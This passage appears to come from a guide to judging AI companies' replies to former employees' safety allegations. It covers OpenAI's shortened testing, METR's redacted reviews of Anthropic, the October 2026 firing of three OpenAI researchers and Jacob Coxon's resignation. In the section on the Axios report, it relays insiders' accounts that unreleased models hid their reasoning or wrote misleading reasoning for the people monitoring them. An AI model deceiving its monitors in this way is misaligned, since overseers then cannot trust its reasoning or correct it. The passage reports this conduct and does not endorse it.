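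The grades measure how far outsiders can check a reply, so even a reply about excellent work can be a bare assertion. OpenAI's investigation of the three researchers it fired in October 2026 counts only as a named process because the company has not published the findings.

### The leak about testing time

The Financial Times report of April 2025 relied on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one person who was still testing OpenAI's models at the time.

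OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests. A spokesperson also told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it wasn't "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. The claim about automation is more useful than the bare assertion of rigour because it explains how a test could get shorter without getting worse. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and grade the answers, which might once have taken a team weeks. The comparison with GPT-4 may also be misleading, since OpenAI was then working out how to do many of these tests for the first time.

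But automation can't speed everything up. If a biologist needs two weeks to find out whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, a faster computer won't cut that to two days. To judge the reply, outsiders would need a list of the tests showing how long each used to take and how long it takes now. Without one, they can't tell how much of the time saved came from automation.

A company can also save time by testing less. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" that the company had updated its Preparedness Framework that month, but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had previously promised to test versions of its models that it had trained further in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests show what a determined misuser might get out of the models. The new framework dropped that promise. If OpenAI also dropped the tests,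 automation does not justify the time saved by skipping them.

Readers would normally look for an answer in the system card, the safety report that companies usually publish with a new model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same week without one, telling TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model". That may have been a fair reason, but without a card readers could not see what the shorter tests had covered for that model.

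### Who was running the Safety Advisory Group

Obsolete had contacted OpenAI that week about a different matter. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had succeeded Mądry as head of Preparedness, had written on LinkedIn that he was now "an intern" on a healthcare team. He had changed jobs three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had not announced it.

The spokesperson replied that OpenAI had recently put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", the internal committee that reviews safeguards. Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months and was deciding which safeguards were necessary. The leadership would rotate, with one-year terms.

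In this case, the company was doing something its critics didn't know about. Someone who left OpenAI in January and complained in April that nobody was in charge of these decisions could have been honest but out of date. The spokesperson also gave a name and a length of time, which other people at OpenAI could have contradicted.

On the other hand, the public had gone two months without knowing who was making some of the company's most important safety decisions, and found out only because a reporter asked about Candela. The company's reply named one person, and the new framework described the group's role but did not list its members. Readers couldn't tell whether Agarwal's colleagues were mostly safety researchers or product managers. They also didn't know how often the company's leaders had overruled the group, which a complaint about authority would depend on.

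### The Axios report on unreleased models

The public can't use the strongest models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been hard or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

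The allegation has the same weakness as an appeal to undisclosed work, because it comes from anonymous people describing systems that nobody outside can test. Two dozen sources is a lot for a leak, but it doesn't show how common the view is among thousands of employees. Outsiders can confirm the part about the unreleased models being very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, but outsiders can't use the proof to judge whether the model is safe.

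Only some of this is about safety resources. If researchers don't know how to control a model, as the sources said, more staff and compute might not be enough. The complaint about authority is clearer. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Mills reports no further details, so readers can't tell what the requirements are or who enforces them. The word "could" also allows for no delay at all, which makes the statement little more than an assertion.

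Anthropic's spokesperson said more, beginning with "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and adding that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. This is the most valuable part of either company's reply because it describes an event that either happened or didn't, but it would have needed the model's name and the dates to be specific. Neither company denied that its employees were worried.

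### A redacted report and the version METR read

Anthropic regularly publishes long documents in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) presents the argument as a series of numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and includes a section on what might be wrong with the argument. Anthropic redacted parts of the report before publishing it, but critics can still look for the weakest claim and attack it, which they can't do with a one-sentence statement from a spokesperson.

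People who read only the public version can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds. In this case there is an answer, because METR, the independent evaluator, also read the private version.

In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

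METR suggested that calling the factor roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agrees with the report's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

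METR had found a different sort of problem in the February report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model and, in summarising the results, had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, and said it would probably have disagreed from the report alone. An inspector can therefore find that a company is right but that its published evidence doesn't show it. The same may be true of a company's reply to a former employee.

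### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research as part of a much larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

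METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was quite uncertain, and said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

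Readers of METR's assessment know that the missing parts matter and that people outside Anthropic have seen them. This is better than an ordinary redacted document, where a black bar might cover a crucial figure or a phone number. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

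The terms of an inspection vary a lot, even between the same two organisations. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, was based only on the internal version of the August report.

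| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 tests, September | Anthropic's own data, one interview and a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto it or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

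Anthropic had the most power over the October review but didn't use it. It made its heaviest redactions to the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more information that a competitor would want. A heavily redacted report can therefore come from a more thorough inspection than an unredacted one, so readers should check what the inspectors saw before judging a report by its redactions.

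None of this work was about whether Anthropic's safety teams had enough resources. But METR did review headcount, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as listing "training compute in each domain" among the data it received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) A company that can show an outsider how much compute it uses for training can presumably also show how much it uses for safety, and such records could do much to settle a dispute like the one over the Superalignment team's 20%.

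### The promises to let evaluators in

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei proposed that every frontier company do this and said Anthropic was starting on its own.

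Anthropic kept the basic promise quickly. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said the company had begun giving METR this access and was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees now had company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can still require some redactions but can't veto publication of METR's conclusions. METR's investigation had been under way since August, so Amodei was partly promising to continue work that had already started.

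The November assessment is about the pace of research, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has kept the rest of the promise. A former employee who says the company broke its word on compute or staffing would want evaluators to check its "safety practices and commitments".

OpenAI has also given METR access, but for specific projects. For METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a resident team like the one at Anthropic. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a broader pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep it without hosting a resident team.

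Some critics think that even a resident team is a poor check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also argued that METR isn't independent enough, since some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR had disclosed. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator.

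Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, because it can't fine Anthropic or stop a launch. The charge that METR is too close to the company looks weaker since November, when METR said publicly that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in July. But investors may welcome news that a company's models are improving so quickly. METR's independence will be tested harder if it finds that Anthropic has denied a safety team resources it needed or broken a promise to one.

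Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks evaluators shouldn't ask for this much trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to judge the evidence for themselves. Otherwise nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thought METR's report on Hugging Face had come fairly close to this standard. Six weeks later, Anthropic's redactions left the acceleration assessment far short of it.

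Members of Congress could also read the withheld evidence without publishing it, and they have powers to obtain it that METR lacks. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. For instance, a full account of how testers got dangerous instructions out of a model would show others how to do it. The company also says that some information, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Keeping that information secret can matter for safety too, since publishing a faster way to train models would help every competitor go faster.

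A company may have a good security reason to hesitate before giving an inspector its most valuable data. Sharing secrets with an inspector is safer than publishing them, but it gives attackers another target. In March 2026 someone stole a key METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

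These reasons justify keeping quiet about how a safety test works, but it is hard to see how a terrorist could use the number of people who ran it or the number of days they had. Compute is a more difficult case, because a rival could learn something from a company's current allocation, though less from an old one. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, and the team's share of compute in the ten months before that can be of little use to a competitor now. If even that is too sensitive to publish, OpenAI could show the records to an auditor, who would announce only a single percentage.

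## Separate replies about the person from replies about the allegation

In some replies, the company discusses only the former employee and not its safety work. It might say that she left before the events she describes, which makes her allegation less likely to be true. It might also say that it fired her for leaking, which is worth knowing but hardly affects whether her allegation is true.

### When a fact about the speaker matters

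A fact about a former employee is relevant to her allegation only if it makes the allegation less likely to be true. Suppose a researcher says that her team received a tenth of its promised compute, and the company replies that she often missed deadlines. Even if she did, that doesn't make her claim about compute less likely. A reply that she never saw the allocation records is relevant, because it gives readers reason to ask where she got her figure.

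| Fact about the speaker | Matters when | Hardly matters when |
|---|---|---|
| Access | She is describing another team, or a decision made in private | She is describing her own work |
| Dates | The events happened before she joined or after she left | She was there at the time |
| Motive | Readers have only her word | Other people can check the claim |
| Record of accuracy | Her earlier claims of the same kind turned out to be wrong | Her past fault had nothing to do with telling the truth |

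Motive is usually the least useful of the four because almost everyone in these disputes has one, yet it is what people argue about most. A dismissed employee may be angry, someone who resigned may want to justify the decision, and the company has customers and investors to reassure. A motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but we can't tell from it what that evidence will be. It can also count in a speaker's favour, as it did when Daniel Kokotajlo, who distrusted OpenAI, said something that helped the company.

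All four matter much less once other people can see the evidence. If the researcher published genuine allocation records, it would make no difference whether she was bitter or had gone to work for a competitor.

Accusations of leaking need particular care. Leaking means breaking a rule about who may know something, so a company that accuses a critic of it is usually implying that the information was real. But a reader who hears that she "mishandled information" may start to doubt her facts, even though the company has not said any of them are wrong.

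### OpenAI's first statement

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the same day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company added that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

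The three researchers had not yet made a public allegation, so the spokesperson was not dodging one. But the statement didn't specify what the information was, who had received it or which procedures the researchers had ignored. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The spokesperson didn't mention such an organisation in the quoted remarks.

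### The letter and posts of 8 October

The researchers said nothing publicly for a week. On 8 October they posted a letter they had sent to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Most of it is about the company's future conduct, but in one section they respond to what they had heard about their dismissals.

The three wrote that they had not leaked information to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. Researchers monitor such models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering, and Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep that possible. The three said the article had undermined this work, so they had no reason to leak the story.

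Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, with permission, and she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. Her messages and the executive's appeared in one inbox, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

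The letter is less specific about the contacts with outsiders. It says that Korbak "made every effort" to follow OpenAI's policies "as they then stood", while the company was still developing its rules for an unprecedented investigation. It also says that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

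All three also posted accounts of what the company told them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him "because of the way I communicated with METR", and that it gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Wang as writing that the reasons OpenAI gave were "simply not adding up".

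Balesni went further than the letter and called the firings "pretextual". He believed OpenAI fired the three because they had put safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. A former employee's conduct is usually a side issue, for example when she says her team was short of compute. It matters here because the researchers alleged that OpenAI had no good reason to fire them, and proof of serious misconduct would count heavily against that.

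### OpenAI's memo and public statement

OpenAI replied to the letter in a memo to its staff and in a post on X. It told NPR that an unnamed research leader had sent the memo on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the researchers went public. In the memo, the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, so its leaders must have had the letter by then. OpenAI may have shared the date to show that public pressure had not changed its position. The memo also says, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

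The post, published on Friday 9 October, repeats that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and says that OpenAI stood by its decision. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI also praised them for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

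OpenAI gave slightly more detail to reporters who asked for it. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It mentioned "a number of violations" to Forlini but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI's post contains one real denial, that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". This cannot be true if Balesni is right about the company's motive. The company also answered the researchers' recommendations separately and did not cite the dismissals as a reason to reject them, which it could easily have done if it wanted to discredit its critics.

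### Comparing the two accounts

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak to The Information | They were not the source and had no reason to leak | Does not name this leak in its quoted statements | The newspaper, which is unlikely to reveal a source |
| Contact with METR | It was Korbak's job | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | METR |
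| Sharing documents with others | Balesni removed sensitive details and kept managers informed | "Mishandled sensitive information" | The recipients, his managers and the board members he spoke to |
| The executive's email | IT left Wang's access on, and she reported her mistake within minutes | Does not mention it in its quoted statements | The executive and the IT staff |
| The rules | OpenAI was still developing some of them | The policies were "clear" | Anyone with a dated copy |
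| The reason for the dismissals | A pretext to punish them for putting safety first | Breach of trust, not speaking out | People who took part in the decision |

The researchers' account is much more specific than the company's. Wang's part of it can be checked almost step by step, because a request to an IT department normally leaves a dated record. If she invented the request, OpenAI could find out in minutes. Each of the company's phrases, "pattern of misconduct", "sensitive information" and "breach of trust", could cover anything from a careless email to the sale of trade secrets.

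The researchers may still be wrong. People can accurately describe the parts of a story that help them and leave out the rest, and OpenAI says this is what happened. When it refers to a breach "beyond what they had disclosed", it is saying that there is more to know, not contradicting the story about the email or Korbak's role with METR. Until the company discloses what it found, outsiders have little way to check the claim.

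The disagreement about the rules is easier to settle. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say some were still changing during the investigation. The two sides could agree on every message Korbak sent to METR and still disagree about whether he was allowed to send it. A dated copy of the policy and the date of each message would show who was right, and OpenAI could provide both without revealing what the messages said.

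OpenAI and Balesni may also be describing the same conduct in different words. An employee who sends a safety organisation more than the rules allow is mishandling information, but he may also be speaking up about safety. In that case, the company could sincerely believe that it fired him only for mishandling information. The two sides would then disagree about how freely safety researchers should be able to talk to outsiders, and neither would need to be lying about the facts.

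### What each side leaves out

OpenAI has not publicly said what each person did. The researchers say two of them had talked to outsiders and the third had opened an email, so it isn't obvious how their conduct forms a single pattern. "More than once" could mean that each of the three broke the rules repeatedly, or that the company counted several violations among them. OpenAI also hasn't said who ran the investigation, or whether the investigators let the three respond to the findings.

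The researchers have also left out details. Their letter doesn't say what Balesni shared, who received it or what he removed. It says he worked "with the understanding that" senior people at OpenAI supported him, which is weaker than saying any of them had approved the documents. The passage about Korbak says he tried to follow the policies and did his best to handle a sensitive investigation with care, but an employee could do both and still break a rule. None of the three says whether a manager had warned them before.

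The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI that a board-level memo had been shared, and says nobody at the company ever raised it with the former employees who wrote the letter. It calls the suspicion "a mistaken assumption" but does not explain what people were assuming. If OpenAI dismissed them partly because of the memo without asking them about it, the investigation would be seriously flawed. The rumours are only office gossip if the memo played no part in the decision, which OpenAI could clarify in a sentence.

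OpenAI holds the records for most of the details the researchers gave. It could confirm or deny Wang's requests to IT, how long she took to report the email, and Balesni's claim that he checked in with his managers. The researchers know things that may not be in any record, such as what they said to outsiders in person. METR knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment to NPR. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since other companies might be less willing to give access to an evaluator that had discussed a client's staff.

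Little has emerged since. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), a recap from 23 October, still reports that OpenAI cites broken rules and that the researchers say they were doing their jobs. Neither side appears to have published the policy, the findings or any of the messages.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. OpenAI answered on 9 October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. The contracts, once public, will show whether this fear was justified, whatever the three did with sensitive information.

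### Why an employer may be unable to give particulars

Employers rarely explain a dismissal in public, for sound reasons. A former employee can sue over a false and damaging statement, and even an employer that wins may spend years in court. Lawyers therefore tend to prefer a phrase like "violated our policies" to a description of what someone did. Details can also identify colleagues who gave evidence, perhaps only because the company promised them confidentiality.

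The misconduct OpenAI alleges is also hard to explain publicly because it involves secrets. To show why a document was sensitive, the company might have to reveal part of what it wanted to protect. It would also confirm to competitors that the information was real and important.

Refusing to comment would also have been risky, because once the Journal had reported the dismissals, many people might have concluded that OpenAI had fired its safety staff for investigating an embarrassing incident. A short statement without details was a natural compromise, and a company with a strong case might have written much the same one.

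These reasons apply much less to the three researchers than to the public. OpenAI could have told each of them in writing which rule they had broken and when, without exposing anything to a competitor. Korbak says it did not, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them. If OpenAI sent such a letter, the researchers could publish or describe it. The company could also show its findings to someone independent, who would report only whether the findings supported the dismissals.

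Privacy is a weaker excuse for withholding details than it was on 1 October, because the company has since told millions of people on X that the researchers, identified by first name, broke its rules and its trust. More details might hurt the researchers further, but they might also help, for example if the breach turned out to be minor.

### What the dispute has to do with safety resources

The dispute is about outside scrutiny and freedom to speak. The letter does not say that OpenAI's safety teams were short of compute, staff or testing time, and the researchers say the Hugging Face investigation and the work with outside auditors are among their proudest achievements. Anyone who cites the firings as evidence that OpenAI underfunds safety is attributing to the researchers an allegation they did not make.

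The dispute is indirectly connected to safety resources. It is partly about whether safety staff have the authority to decide what to show an outside expert or must get approval each time. OpenAI also has three fewer experienced people working on safety, at least until it replaces them. The larger effect may be on what the public hears. If the remaining employees are afraid to talk, as the letter says, they are less likely to reveal a shortage of compute or a rushed test.

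The researchers' evidence for that fear is limited because they had lost access to the company by the time their colleagues were reacting to the news, so they relied on what people told them. OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns doesn't settle whether employees are afraid, because they can fear something their employer would never do. An anonymous survey of the safety staff would be better evidence than either side's word.

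Suppose Korbak later alleged that his team had lacked compute in the summer of 2026. OpenAI could truthfully reply that it had fired him for breaking its rules on information, but this would be nearly irrelevant, because he was there at the time and would have known what his team received. The dismissal might give him a motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to ask his former colleagues or look for records.

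### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In the best-known earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired him and Pavel Izmailov, a colleague who had also spent time on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Their source was a person with knowledge of the situation, and it wasn't clear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked. As in 2026, the company had investigated internally first, according to Silicon UK.

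Aschenbrenner later gave his own version, which Mowshowitz summarised in June 2024. He had written a memo about protecting OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident he shared it with the board, and he said that HR gave him an official warning for doing so. He also said that, before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety, the Superalignment team's "loyalty" and his actions when the board tried to remove Altman. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak involved a brainstorming document on preparing for AGI safely, which he had shared with three outside researchers.

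In both cases, OpenAI's ground for dismissing the researcher was his handling of information, and the researcher gave a more detailed account in which he had annoyed his managers by raising a concern. But Aschenbrenner said what he had shared, while the 2026 letter does not describe Balesni's documents. The similarity is some evidence that OpenAI treats awkward safety researchers harshly. It would also appear if people who feel strongly about safety are more willing to share things they shouldn't, and OpenAI enforces its rules.

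Neither explanation affects Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI broke its 20% pledge. A proven leak would show that he was careless or disloyal with secrets, but the team could still have gone without the chips it was promised. The date he left matters a little more, because he could not have seen what the team received in the last weeks before OpenAI closed it.

### Jacob Coxon

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the race to superintelligence, some critics outside the company argued that he had not been there long enough to be taken seriously. This was not Anthropic's reply. Readers who blame a company for everything its defenders write will judge it by arguments it never made.

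Someone who has worked at a company only briefly is a poor witness to how its safety culture has changed over several years, or to a promise its leaders made before he arrived. If Coxon had alleged that Anthropic used to give its safety teams more compute, his critics would have been right to object that he hadn't been there long enough, and he would have needed documents or longer-serving colleagues to support the claim.

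But his warning was mostly about where the whole industry is heading, and much of the evidence is public. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in, which happened at OpenAI, contributed to his decision to leave. Someone who had never worked at Anthropic could make the same argument from the same incident, and critics would have to answer it without mentioning the former employee's work history. The length of his stay affects only how much weight to give his inside knowledge.

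## Work out what a company concedes when it agrees with its critic

While outsiders argued about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, some of the colleagues he had just left said he was right. Agreement like this is easy to misread, because a company can accept that a danger is real without admitting fault or promising to change.

### Diagnosis, blame and remedy

An allegation often contains a *diagnosis* (what is wrong), *blame* (who behaved badly) and a *remedy* (what should happen next). Suppose the invented researcher writes that her company's next model could be dangerous, and that managers made this more likely by giving her team a tenth of the compute it was promised. She says the company should stop training the model until her team has the rest. The chief executive replies, "She's right, these systems are dangerous, and we all need to be more careful."

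He has conceded the diagnosis but hasn't mentioned the compute, and "more careful" could mean anything from a six-month delay to an extra meeting. Executives usually find the diagnosis easiest to concede because it is about the technology, which their competitors are building too. Marking each part separately is therefore useful.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon was a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation in seven posts on the evening of 8 September 2026. The blogger paddo (2026) quotes several of them in *I Agree With Jacob*.

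He said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", because both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first", believing that nobody else would act responsibly.

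He suggested that a solution might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that the final stage of AI development should not start "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat).

Coxon's allegation is narrower than it sounds. He told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was alleging that taking part in the race at all is irresponsible, not that Anthropic had denied a safety team resources or skipped a test. Stanciuc (2026) similarly noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

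Coxon's remark about cutting corners counts in Anthropic's favour, since it weakened his own case and he had no obvious reason to protect the company. He had left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. But the remark doesn't establish that Anthropic's safety teams had enough resources, because he had been at the company for four months, in pretraining, and could easily have missed a shortage on one of them.

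### The companies' own statements

Anthropic's official reply was much cooler than its employees' posts. It told CBS News that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a spokesperson as saying Anthropic had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or strengthen its safeguards.

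The line about safeguards doesn't contradict Coxon. He accused two of the leading companies of irresponsibility, and a company could have the best safeguards in an irresponsible industry. The line would also fit a complaint about cyberattacks or bioweapons. The policy is more useful because outsiders can read it and ask whether Anthropic has followed it.

The spokesperson said that, as a remedy, Anthropic wanted the industry to find a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". But Coxon was worried about AI that improves itself, and slower releases would not stop a company from building such AI and running it internally for months before releasing anything.

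Anthropic gave CNN a different answer. It referred reporters to a follow-up post in which Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, explained that present AI posed little risk of this kind, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Coxon had not claimed otherwise. He said AI was safe for people to use today, as CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reported. As a reply to Coxon, the follow-up was a substituted claim, though it helped anyone who had seen only the headlines and thought Claude was an immediate threat to their life.

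OpenAI had employed Coxon for most of the three years, so it had at least as much to answer. It declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution", which does not describe what OpenAI had been doing.

Four days after the resignation, Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei, who had published an essay calling for slower progress, rather than with the employee who had resigned. Altman wrote that letting in independent evaluators, as Amodei had promised to do, was "a great idea, and we will do the same". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reprints the post. Altman readily conceded that there was more to do, as he had in 2024 when he said of Jan Leike, "he's right". This time he added a promise that outsiders can check, but he did not say whether OpenAI had been acting irresponsibly.

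### What Hubinger and Marks agreed with

Hubinger's first post did far more than any official statement to make people take Coxon seriously. He wrote that Coxon was "correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Later in the post, which the writer Cal Newport reprints in full, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is "trying its best" but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is "not clearly on track to".

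Coxon used the phrase "earnestly believe" in his post about what AI developers think, so "here" probably refers to that post, not the whole thread. Hubinger was confirming that Coxon had described those beliefs accurately. His only remark about the company's conduct, that it was trying its best, is more a defence than an admission of fault.

Hubinger's admission that there is no plan goes further than anything in Coxon's quoted posts, and he is in charge of the work. But he didn't concede that Anthropic gave the work too few resources. A well-funded team can fail to solve a hard problem, and he didn't say whether more staff or compute would help.

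Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, came closer to addressing blame. He wrote in a post that developers carry on despite the danger because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing less responsible competitors. Coxon had described Anthropic's reasoning in much the same way, but didn't mention money in the quoted passage. As a current employee, Marks had no reason to exaggerate the role of profit. His post supports Coxon's account of why the race continues, but he wrote it in a personal capacity, so it can't count as a concession by the company.

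These posts spread quickly, and several reports changed what they said. Gold and colleagues wrote that Hubinger put the risk *under* 10%, which reverses his meaning. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, gives the figure as greater than 10%, as do Newport and City AM. According to the summary of paddo's article, Hubinger predicted extinction "this decade", but he wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. His timeline was less alarming than Coxon's, which ended with the 2020s.

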